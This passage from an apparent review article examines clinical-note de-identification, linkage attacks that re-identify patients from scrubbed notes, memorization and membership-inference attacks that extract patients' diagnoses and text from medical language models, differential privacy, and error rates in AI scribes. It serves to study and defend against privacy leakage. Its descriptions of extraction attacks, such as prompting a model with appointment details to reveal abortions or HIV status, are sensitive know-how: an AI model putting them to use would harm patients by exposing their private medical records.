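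Encoders raised the scores further, but the results for prompted models are hard to reconcile. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) collects the published figures. On notes from the 2014 contest, one study reports an F1 of 0.96 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 0.58 for GPT-4 prompted without examples. Another study reports 0.99 for GPT-4, also without examples. The studies differ in their prompts, selection of notes and scoring.

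Two of the studies report only accuracy, which means little when identifiers are rare. In Aghakasiri and colleagues' sample of MIMIC notes, identifiers made up less than 5% of the tokens.

### What 99.2% leaves out

Prompting a model on an outside company's servers means sending that company the names the hospital wants to protect, so some teams run models on hospital computers instead. In a German study, Wiest and colleagues tested eight such models on 250 clinical letters. Each model listed the identifiers it found, and ordinary code then deleted the matching text, so the model could not rewrite the rest of the letter. With Llama 3 70B, this method removed 99.2% of the characters that carried identifying information.

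The German study targeted only the details in a letter's header, which were the patient's name, date of birth, number and address. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, point out that this list excluded dates of care, clinicians' names and hospitals. They used a longer list to test their own local tool on 500 synthetic Greek discharge summaries, and it removed 96.6% of the identifiers. Of the 271 it missed or only partly removed, 254 were dates or details of a hospital. Only 14, all fragments of a patient's home address, would have been errors under the German study's list, so the two studies' percentages are of little use for judging which tool is better.

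A tool can also remove a high percentage of identifying characters and still miss whole names. If 250 letters each contained 100 identifying characters, a tool that removed 99.2% of them would leave 200 characters, enough for 20 complete ten-character names.

A hospital that wants to release notes needs to know how many of them still contain an identifier. The Greek summaries had about 16 identifiers each. If a tool misses 3.4% of identifiers, and the misses are independent, the share of notes with at least one left over is

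1 − 0.966^16 ≈ 0.42

Rorris and colleagues found leftover pieces of identifying text in 42.0% of the notes. Most were harmless fragments of the hospital's letterhead. No patient's own full name, date of birth or phone number remained, but three notes contained a complete detail linked to the patient, such as a relative's phone number. The identifiers in the synthetic notes followed layouts that the team had fixed in advance, however, and real notes are less consistent.

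### Identifiers that the annotators missed

All these scores depend on the reference labels being right. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, published in August 2026, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues tested eight language models and several older tools on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, but the team found errors in these reference labels.

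| System | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | Rules | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| TiDE | Rules and named entity recognition | 75.9% | about 80% |
| OpenMed PII | Encoder | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompted | 98.3% | 69.8% |

The table is somewhat unfair to TiDE, Stanford's tool, because TiDE normally also receives a list of each patient's known identifiers. On 49 other notes from the same hospital, with mostly standard identifiers, the best language model scored only slightly higher than TiDE, with an F1 of 0.894 against 0.866.

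Many of Claude's misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When the team named these kinds of terms in the prompt, Claude found 48 of the 61 it had missed. It also removed more text that it should have kept, which lowered its precision from 88% to 81%.

Some of this apparent over-removal was correct. The models had removed 414 pieces of text that the annotators had left unmarked. An expert checked 49 of them and judged all to be identifiers. The team then corrected the labels on the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the corrected labels, Claude's recall on these notes fell from 97% to 85% using the original prompt, but was 98% using a revised prompt that included the local terms. The effect would probably be smaller on other notes, because the team picked these for their disagreement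 and wrote the revised prompt after studying errors in the same collection.

Whether the law requires the removal of these terms is disputed. Palacios and colleagues argue that hospital names fall under Safe Harbor's last category, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". Rorris and colleagues read the rule as not covering a hospital's letterhead. HHS's guidance partly supports this second reading, since it does not require hospitals to remove doctors' names and lets them keep a place name if its connection to the patient is unclear. However, a specialist hospital, a rare cancer and a year could together narrow the search to a few children, whether or not Safe Harbor covers hospital names.

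Average recall can also hide differences in how well a tool protects different groups of patients. A tool that recognises common English surnames better than others would more often expose patients with other surnames. Palacios and colleagues could not check for this because they had never extracted the details that define such groups, which were among those they were removing.

### Medical facts removed by mistake

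A tool can reach perfect recall by deleting the whole note, so the text it removes wrongly matters too. Aghakasiri and colleagues tested tools on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries, after replacing the missing identifiers in both with invented ones. For each tool, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrong redactions and decided whether each had changed something clinically relevant. The last column below multiplies that share by the tool's total number of wrong redactions to give a rough estimate of how many were clinically relevant.

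| Notes | Tool | Wrong redactions | Share affecting clinical facts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 4% | 800 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | 800 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,404 | 18% | 400 |
| MIMIC summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | 28,000 |
| MIMIC summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | 9,000 |
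| MIMIC summaries | Llama 3.3 70B | 50,158 | 50% | 25,000 |

Llama had the worst share on the referral letters but probably did the least damage, because it made so few wrong redactions. The older tools' mistakes there may often have been removing the names of doctors and clinics, which the team had chosen to keep and which rarely affect the medical content. On the MIMIC summaries, Llama damaged an estimated total of about 13 facts per note. ClinicalBERT's total was lower, perhaps partly because it had already been trained on MIMIC. Physicians rated most of the clinically relevant changes as severe for every tool and both sets of notes.

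Such errors are harder to notice when a tool replaces identifiers with realistic fake ones. This method, called hiding in plain sight, makes a missed name difficult to tell from the fake names around it. It also avoids the placeholders that made an encoder trained on MIMIC worse at finding real names. But Rorris and colleagues' tool sometimes mistook a drug, or a disease named after a doctor, for a person and replaced it with an invented name, leaving no gap in the text. The tool altered 2.8% of the clinical terms they checked, and three quarters of the altered terms were drug names or terms containing a surname.

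### Matching notes to people

An attacker can identify a patient even if the note doesn't contain a name. In a linkage attack, they combine details that are harmless on their own and look for the person who matches them in another source, such as a voter list. Researchers have estimated that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code is unique for more than half of US residents. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the code are unique for only 0.04%. This difference is a good argument for Safe Harbor's limits on dates and places, at least for data in tables.

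Clinical notes contain much more than these three details. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained two encoders to match the notes of heart failure patients in New York to the patients' entries in a database of several thousand people. Even after a de-identification tool had masked over 20% of the text, the encoders matched about 9% of the notes to the right patient.

This rate is probably much higher than for ordinary notes. Morris and colleagues chose one set of notes per patient, favouring those with many of the details in the database, because their attack had worked poorly on notes chosen without regard to content. The masking tool may also have missed some identifiers. In one case the encoders needed only age, sex and city to identify the patient, and Safe Harbor would have removed the city.

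In February 2026, Jiang, Liu and colleagues published a larger attack in *Paradox of De-identification*. They scrubbed 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at New York University's hospitals with Philter, a rule-based tool whose developers report that it finds 99.5% of identifying tokens in notes from their own hospital. They then fine-tuned the smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters, to predict from the scrubbed text the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, as well as the month and year of the note. They trained the model on 80% of the patients and kept 10% for the attack.

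BERT predicted all six attributes better than chance, even with only 1,000 training notes. It identified the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, unsurprisingly, since a note may contain "she" or "pregnant". The attack then found everyone in a patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

### One in 300

The risk to a patient is the product of two probabilities:

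P(identified) = P(patient is in the matched group) × P(attacker picks the patient from the group)

Jiang and colleagues calculate the first by multiplying the success rates for the six predictions, which is exact only if the predictions' errors are independent. The second is 1 divided by the size of the group.

The six attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations, so 170,283 patients spread evenly would form groups of about 30. If, for example, the attacker predicts all six attributes correctly for one note in ten, the risk is 0.10 × 1/30, or 0.33%. The attacker can also accept either of the two most likely boroughs. This might put the patient in the group 15% of the time, but if the group doubled to 60 people, the risk would fall to 0.25%.

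Jiang and colleagues tried every such setting, and the highest risk was 0.34%, or about one patient in 300. An attacker who always guessed the most common value of each attribute would reach at most 0.0091%, or about one in 11,000. This 37-fold difference somewhat overstates BERT's advantage, because sex and year may legally stay in a de-identified note. A person could often read them there and would then do much better than the guesser.

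To find out where the information comes from, the team predicted the borough from different parts of the record. The AUROCs below are on a 100-point scale, so 50 is no better than chance.

| Text given to BERT | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 58.6 |
| De-identified note | 78.4 |
| Original note | 82.8 |

Removing identifiers from the notes lowered BERT's score by only 4.4 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that the law treats as safe. They argue that this is because a patient's identity influences diagnoses and hobbies as well as addresses. In their example, a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage suggests a woman from a wealthy area, even with her address removed.

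The diagnosis result supports this most directly, but the effect is small. The score of 78.4 is harder to interpret, because the hospital system has three locations, and the name of a clinic or building that Philter missed could reveal the borough. Palacios and colleagues found that tools often miss such terms. The score for original notes is also surprisingly low, since a home address would reveal the borough. Perhaps many notes had no address in the part that BERT read. If so, there was little to scrub, and the small gap is weaker evidence of how well scrubbing works.

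Jiang and colleagues used labelled notes from the same hospital and assumed that the attacker held the full list of its patients, advantages that an outsider would lack. A voter list gives a person's name and address but not the month of a hospital visit or the type of insurance. An attacker with a partial list would often find that the patient wasn't on it.

In other ways the attack was weak. BERT is very small by current standards, and the attacker used no outside clues to choose within the group. In the example above, someone who knew from a news story or a social media post which of the 30 people had the illness would succeed 10% of the time instead of 0.33%. Palacios and colleagues cite a study that used news reports to uniquely match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital data, which contained no names or addresses. Because some assumptions raise the success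 rate and others lower it, the 0.34% figure is better read as the result of one particular attack than as the conservative lower bound Jiang and colleagues call it.

The figure also does not scale up as they suggest. They apply it to 278 million city residents and conclude that accepting this risk would expose more than 800,000 people. That would require an attacker to have a separate patient list, of about the same size, for each hospital. On a single national list, far more people would match the same six attributes, so an attacker would be far less likely to pick the right one.

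### Whether Safe Harbor is enough

Jiang and colleagues object to Safe Harbor because it treats data as either identified or safe, when the risk is a matter of degree. They argue that perfect de-identification of clinical text is impossible, since the medical content that makes a note useful also contains information about who the patient is. They also think the large market for de-identified records discourages hospitals from looking for better protection. Among other changes, they want stricter vetting for riskier data, regular audits of who has access, and a right for patients to know how others use their records.

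One argument for keeping the system is that no one claimed it would be perfect. HHS describes Safe Harbor as a simple method that lowers the risk enough to allow research on treatments and health policy, and its guidance does not expect a hospital to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skill at re-identification. Knowing of studies like this one does not, by itself, give a hospital "actual knowledge" that its notes are identifiable. Most of the comparisons in earlier sections also depended on shared notes. An attack that names the right person only once in 300 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't check the answer.

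The experiment gives good reason to doubt that removing 18 kinds of identifier makes free text safe to publish, but much weaker reason to stop sharing notes with researchers who have signed an agreement not to identify anyone, as MIMIC's users must. HIPAA does not require such an agreement for de-identified data. Requiring one for clinical notes would address the risk more directly than adding to the list of identifiers.

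Expert determination already allows a hospital to measure the risk for its own notes. Morris and colleagues suggest trying to re-identify patients in a dataset before releasing it, and masking more text until the success rate falls below a chosen limit, such as 1%. The New York notes would have met that limit with an average of 0.34%, but such an average can include patients with rare diseases whose own risk is far higher. A hospital would therefore also need to find and withhold the notes that are easiest to match. Jiang and colleagues want the same caution for models trained on de-identified notes, because a model may reproduce parts of its training text.

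## What models remember of patients' records, 2021–2026

A hospital may want to share a model trained on its notes without sharing the notes. That is safe only if nobody can recover the notes from the model. Researchers check for memorization, a model's ability to reproduce text or facts from its training records. They also try membership inference, an attempt to determine only whether a given record was in the training data.

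In 2021, tests on encoders recovered little information from patients' records. Generative models have since reproduced long passages of the notes they were trained on. In a 2026 experiment, an attacker who knew the details of a patient's last appointment could often find out from a model that she had had an abortion.

### Early attacks on encoders

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* whether a hospital could safely publish a BERT trained on notes that still contained names. They filled MIMIC-III's name placeholders with invented names and trained several versions of BERT on these notes. They assumed an attacker who knew a patient's name and wanted to learn the patient's conditions.

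The first attack ranked diagnosis codes by the model's score for how well each fitted a patient's name. Its AUROC was 0.61, better than chance but much worse than the 0.93 from ranking the codes by how common they were, with the same list for every patient. A second attack trained a small classifier on BERT's representation of a name and a condition. It reached 0.92, but it reached 0.93 when the team left out the name, so it had learned which conditions are common rather than who had them.

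Only 0.3% of sentences in MIMIC contain a patient's last name, so Lehman and colleagues trained another version with the patient's name at the start of every sentence. The first attack still scored only 0.62. They also generated random text with this version and ranked the names in it by how much more likely they were under this model than under ordinary BERT. Of the top 100 names, 84 belonged to patients in the notes, but the names seldom appeared with a correct condition.

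Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, studied an attacker who already held a snippet of a patient's record and wanted to know whether the model had trained on it. A model usually predicts its training text slightly better than new text. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "yes" if the model's loss on the snippet is below its average loss on the training text. The measure of success is

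leakage = P("yes" | snippet in training data) − P("yes" | snippet not in training data)

If an attacker says "yes" to 57% of the training snippets and 50% of the others, the leakage is 7%. The highest leakage in the study was about that much, and it came from GPT-2, an early generative model, when the attacker could inspect the model's internal calculations. Smaller models leaked as little as 2%. Leakage rose when the attacker pooled all the snippets from one patient, and tended to be higher for patients with rare combinations of diagnoses.

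### Why encoders were a poor guide

BERT is trained only to fill in hidden words, so Lehman and colleagues needed an indirect sampling method to get running text out of it. A generative model is trained to continue a text. If a passage appears several times in the training data, the model can lower its loss by memorizing it, and an attacker then needs only the beginning to extract the rest.

The 2021 results already suggested this difference, since GPT-2 leaked more than a BERT of the same size. Size also matters, and the generative model in the 2026 experiment has about 80 times as many parameters as the smaller BERT. Lehman and colleagues warned that generative models and larger models might memorize more.

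### Passages copied word for word

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the first 50 tokens of a training document. They counted the document as memorized if the model's continuation shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with the original.

Me-LLaMA, whose training text included MIMIC notes, did this for 15.3% of the MIMIC-III documents tested, compared with 0.1% for a general Llama 2. Me-LLaMA had 13 billion parameters and Llama 2 had 7 billion, but that can hardly explain a 150-fold difference. With a stricter threshold of 50 matching tokens, Me-LLaMA's rate was 5.4%.

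These passages contained few if any real names, because MIMIC-III is de-identified. Some may also have been standard wording. The team read 800 passages that another medical model, Meditron, had memorized from guidelines and research papers, and found that 192 were copies of one website's disclaimer.

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, training it on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals that still contained identifiers. The accuracy of the model's first suggestion rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. An attacker who had the first 50 tokens of a record could get the model to produce a matching run of 30 tokens in 2.3% of cases, and in 28.2% of cases with the first 500 tokens. The rates for the original Llama 3 were 0% and 7.2%, so some of the matches with long openings probably came from predictable wording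 or from text already in the opening.

In 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model produced 3,192 items of PHI that matched the patient's record. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Some may have been doctors' names, since the team's example is a doctor who signed a report. The count covers only the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how many ages and dates the original model would have guessed or copied from the opening.

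Software found these items, and the team checked each one against the record. They also read 200 outputs that overlapped with their source and found another 128 details they considered sensitive, including 19 about histories such as drug or alcohol use. The software had missed 30 identifiers in these outputs, but 23 of them were the patient's sex, which HIPAA does not list as an identifier.

Developers often stop training early to prevent memorization, but this would have helped only partly in a related medical model trained on the Yale records. Its diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh pass through the records, but copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. Stopping at the seventh pass would have kept the copying rate at 7.5%, instead of the 11.6% it reached by the tenth.

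Later training does not reliably remove memorized text either. Li and colleagues report that up to 87% of memorized content survived further fine-tuning, but that figure comes from a test of Meditron on clinical guidelines, not patients' records. They calculated it by dividing the number of passages memorized both before and after fine-tuning by the number memorized at either time. Of the passages memorized beforehand, about 93% survived in that test and between 59% and 83% in the others. The fine-tuning used LoRA, and adjusting all the weights might have erased more.

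### What appointment details can reveal

An attacker who has the opening of a note already has part of the patient's record. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what people could learn from a model if they knew less than that. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices in 44 US states. The notes contained patients' names and other identifiers. Each of the 26,948 patients had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

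The weakest attacker knew only public facts: the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. Others also knew the patient's name, or the name and some medications, after the team had removed any that pointed to the diagnosis. The next attacker had the details in an appointment reminder: name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, doctor and location. The two strongest also had parts of the latest note: one had the reason for the visit, and the other had both the reason and the account of the illness.

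A model can sometimes predict a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex, even if the patient's notes were not in its training data. To separate such predictions from memorization, the team chose 400 patients for each diagnosis, half from the training data and half from outside it. About half of each group had the diagnosis. The groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes, although the match on sex was poor for HIV. If an attack works equally well on patients outside the training data, the model is probably relying on general patterns.

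The table gives the AUROC for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker knew | Abortion | HIV | Depression | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details and reason for visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
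| Appointment details, reason and account of illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

When the attack used public facts, it worked no better on patients in the training data than on others. When it used appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, and the difference was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. Family members, billing staff and anyone who sees a confirmation email may know these appointment details.

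The AUROCs exclude every output that did not indicate whether the patient had the diagnosis. With appointment details, only 76 of 200 outputs indicated this for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. According to counts derived from the published figures, the model correctly disclosed an abortion for 58 of the 101 patients who had had one, and HIV for 31 of the 91 who had it. It wrongly attributed an abortion to one patient and HIV to none. An attacker would therefore often learn nothing, but could usually trust a disclosure that a patient had the diagnosis.

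That confidence depends partly on how common the diagnosis is. About half of the test patients had each diagnosis, but only 7.7% of the patients in the training data had had an abortion. If the test patients had matched that percentage and the error rates had stayed the same, about 83% of the abortion disclosures would have been correct, instead of 98%.

The model also copied a lot of text from patients' notes. When the attacker used public facts, 4.8% of the tokens in an average output belonged to runs of at least 30 tokens from the patient's own notes. For the strongest attacker, the figure was 85.6%. Appointment details were enough to get at least one such run in 95.9% of outputs. These outputs drew on nearly three of the patient's notes on average, even though the attacker knew about only one visit.

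Much of the copied text was harmless. With appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Of the copied passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes. Me-LLaMA's 15.3% therefore can't be read as the share of records from which the model revealed something private.

### How far the result applies

The leakage was probably higher because the notes were not de-identified and the model was trained on them three times. Its loss on notes from other patients rose from 0.409 after the first pass to 0.420 after the second and 0.447 after the third, while its loss on the training notes kept falling. Stopping after one pass would have produced a model that predicted new notes better and probably leaked less, but Ronaghi and colleagues report leakage results only after the third.

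The appointment details also appear at the top of the notes in this collection, so in the training text they often came just before a patient's history. That may explain part of the jump between the third and fourth rows of the table. A hospital whose notes are laid out differently could get a different result.

The model had no later training as a chatbot. Such training might make it less likely to recite notes, or more likely to answer questions about a patient. Meditron retained most of its memorized guidelines after fine-tuning, so a hospital shouldn't assume that chat training would remove the problem. The leakage results come from one model trained on one collection, so they show that such leakage can happen but don't measure how often it does.

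The scoring also needed a lot of human checking. GPT-5 judged whether each output disclosed a diagnosis, and it often counted a symptom as a disclosure. Reviewers overturned 890 of the 1,084 positive verdicts that relied on symptoms alone. A hospital that ran the same audit without human review would overestimate its leakage.

### Weaker signals

Membership inference has remained difficult. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model trained on de-identified MIMIC-IV data to answer questions about patients' records. The attacker had a question and answer about a patient and could see the probability the model gave each token of the answer.

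Nemecek and colleagues tested an attack meant to distinguish 10,000 training examples from 10,000 others, and it had an AUROC of 0.54. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack recognised only 1.5% of the training examples. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so the attacker did not need the exact text. The researchers used an existing split of the data, so a signal this small could partly reflect other differences between the two sets.

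Knowing that someone's record is in MIMIC-IV reveals little more than that they were a patient at one Boston hospital. But if a model were trained only on the records of people with HIV, knowing that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

Models of structured records raise a similar question about guessing and memorization. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV that predicts sequences of medical codes instead of words. An attacker who knew only a patient's age learned almost nothing about infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62. With the first 50 codes of the patient's record, the AUROCs rose to 0.72 to 0.75.

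A good model should make some of these predictions anyway. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is sound medical reasoning. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls.

To investigate such cases, the team changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change made the prediction disappear, the model might have memorized one person's record. In two examples, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. Membership inference found no significant signal in this model either. Tonekaboni and colleagues did not compare the diagnosis predictions with those for matched patients outside the training data. Three of them later made that comparison as part of Ronaghi's team.

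### Removing duplicates and identifiers

Language models are more likely to memorize repeated text, which is common in clinical notes. Li and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before training. Ronaghi and colleagues find that 37.5% of the copied passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes, and conclude that copying text forward from one note to the next probably increases memorization.

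The 37.5% figure alone is weak evidence for this. Steinkamp and colleagues found that half the words in one health system's notes were duplicates, so 37.5% may be no higher than the rate for text the model didn't memorize. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the duplicates, which neither study did. Removing duplicates is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and shortens training, but it would leave in a diagnosis that doctors word differently at every visit.

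De-identification would deprive an attacker of the name and dates that worked so well in Ronaghi's experiment. The team did not repeat the experiment on de-identified notes, so it is unknown how much leakage would remain. De-identification tools miss some identifiers, and a model might still reveal a diagnosis to someone who knew enough of the patient's medical history.

### Differential privacy

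Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Training involves chance, so the same records can produce slightly different models. Let M(D) be the model trained on records D, and let D′ be the same collection with one record added or removed. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

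Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ allows for a small chance of failure and should be less than 1 divided by the number of records. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. When ε is 8, the factor rises to almost 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

Differential privacy also limits membership inference. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of those in it. The attack on Llemr correctly flagged 1.5%, although the model's developers had not used differential privacy, as far as the study describes. Known attacks can therefore be weaker than the formal limit allows.

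Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns from each batch of B examples. The software calculates each example's gradient g_i, which determines how that example would change the parameters. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise:

ḡ = (1/B) [Σ_i g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

The limit prevents one unusual record from having a large effect, and the noise N hides much of the effect that remains. The developer sets the amount of noise by choosing σ.

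Jagannatha and colleagues trained BERT on MIMIC-III with different amounts of noise to measure how much the noise worsened its predictions. The table shows the loss on hidden words after one pass through the notes (lower is better).

| Training on notes | ε | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | no notes used | 3.49 |
| Ordinary | no guarantee | 0.59 |
| Private, σ = 0.01 | very large | 2.00 |
| Private, σ = 0.1 | 403 | 3.82 |
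| Private, σ = 1 | 0.63 | 5.65 |
| Private, σ = 2 | 0.22 | 6.15 |

With ε below 1, training on clinical notes made BERT worse at predicting them. A loss of 3.49 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct word, and a loss of 5.65 to about 0.35%. A second pass made the private models even worse.

Results were better on the MedNLI reasoning test. Most of the private models scored between 77.6%, the score for ordinary BERT, and 80.2%, the score for the model trained on notes without added noise. This comparison may overstate their quality, because the team averaged the best three of eight runs and took BERT's score from another study.

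Jagannatha and colleagues argue that the formal guarantee is too pessimistic to be useful. At σ = 0.01, the model learned a good deal from the notes, and the attacks they tried gained at most about 1%, despite the very large ε. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but a formal guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried yet, and a very large ε removes that advantage.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In this experiment, a record was a snippet of text, and each patient could contribute up to 50. For a group of k related records, the standard rule replaces ε with kε and δ with k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. With ε = 0.63, δ = 0.000001 and 50 snippets, ε rises to about 31 and δ to far above 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this rule gives no guarantee for a patient with 50 snippets. A hospital that wants to protect patients would have to limit the influence of each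 patient's whole record, which would probably require more noise or more patients.

### Identifiers that still surfaced

*Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether differential privacy keeps identifiers out of a model's output. The team fine-tuned three generative models on 1,304 notes from the 2014 i2b2 contest. They then gave each model key phrases from the real notes, with identifiers left out, and had it write a synthetic version of each note. Finally, they counted the real notes whose identifiers still appeared in their synthetic versions.

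The table gives averages over three runs with up to 100 key phrases per extraction method. Coverage is the share of the requested phrases that appeared in the synthetic notes.

| Model | Notes affected, ε = 1 | Notes affected, no privacy | Coverage, ε = 1 | Coverage, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 29 | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 25 | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 49 | 5.3% | 24.1% |

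For Llama 3.1, differential privacy reduced the number of affected notes by only two. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that differential privacy alone does not make synthetic notes comply with HIPAA. This also follows from its definition, which only limits the influence of any one record. A name, date or other identifier that occurs in many notes can still appear in the synthetic notes.

However, the small reduction does not prove that the private model memorized 27 patients' identifiers, because the count includes ages, cities and dates. A model could guess some of these from the key phrases or produce common ones by coincidence, which would also explain why such strict protection made so little difference. When the team used more key phrases with Llama 2, more notes were affected with differential privacy at ε = 1 (20) than without it (14).

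GPT-2 improved most, but its synthetic notes also became much less useful. They included only about 5% of the requested phrases, down from 24%, so they had less to do with the real patients. The two Llama models included about as many of the requested phrases as before. A hospital would need to measure both leakage and usefulness before deciding whether to use the protection.

### Restricting access to the model

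Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to consider publishing a model only if its training notes were fully de-identified. This condition is hard to meet for a large collection because, as Jagannatha and colleagues point out, only software can de-identify that much text, and it may do so imperfectly.

Keeping the weights private makes some attacks harder. In Jagannatha's tests, attackers who could inspect a model's internal calculations learned more than those who saw only its errors. But Ronaghi's attack used only generated text, so it could work through an ordinary online service. A hospital with such a model would have to control who can use it as well as who can download it.

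Even access limited to hospital staff could be a problem. A billing clerk may know when a patient last came in and which doctor the patient saw without having permission to read the notes. Li and colleagues mention leaving some information out of training and letting the model retrieve it when needed. A hospital that did this with patients' notes could check each user's permission before the model received a note, whereas it can't attach a separate permission to every fact stored in a model's weights.

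## Wrong, unequal and tampered output, 2023–2026

Unlike an encoder, a generative model can add a symptom the patient never had to the record. Given a note that says "Stopped lisinopril because of cough", it might write that the patient had a rash, or leave out the cough. A later doctor might then prescribe lisinopril again. These errors matter more now that hospitals use generative models to write notes as well as read them. Many clinics have AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for a clinician to correct and sign.

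### Counting invented and omitted facts

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock primary care consultations. The team ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, checking whether the transcript supported every sentence and whether the note left out anything relevant. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

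| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invented statement was more likely than an omission to be a major error. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors. About 30% of the invented statements contradicted the consultation, for example by denying something the patient or doctor had said.

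Changing the prompt had a large effect. The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for four of the experiments.

| Procedure | Major inventions | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Same, with more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed output format, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

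The style rules required GPT-4, among other things, to include important negative findings and always state whether the patient had drug allergies. Listing the facts first made every kind of error more common. Developers therefore need to recount errors after changing a prompt.

The paper concludes that its best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers, who in an earlier study made one error and four omissions per note. The evidence for this is weak. The second prompt in the table left out 84 statements in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, and different reviewers counted the human omissions. The team also compared successive prompts on the same consultations, so the best prompts may do less well on new consultations. All seven researchers list an affiliation with Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. The lead author also has a post at a London hospital trust.

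### Newer scribes and real visits

Published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Part of this range comes from what researchers count. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention, and the inventions are independent, the share of notes with at least one is

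1 − 0.9853^29 ≈ 0.35

The same model could therefore have an error rate of 1.5% or 35%, depending on whether the denominator is sentences or notes.

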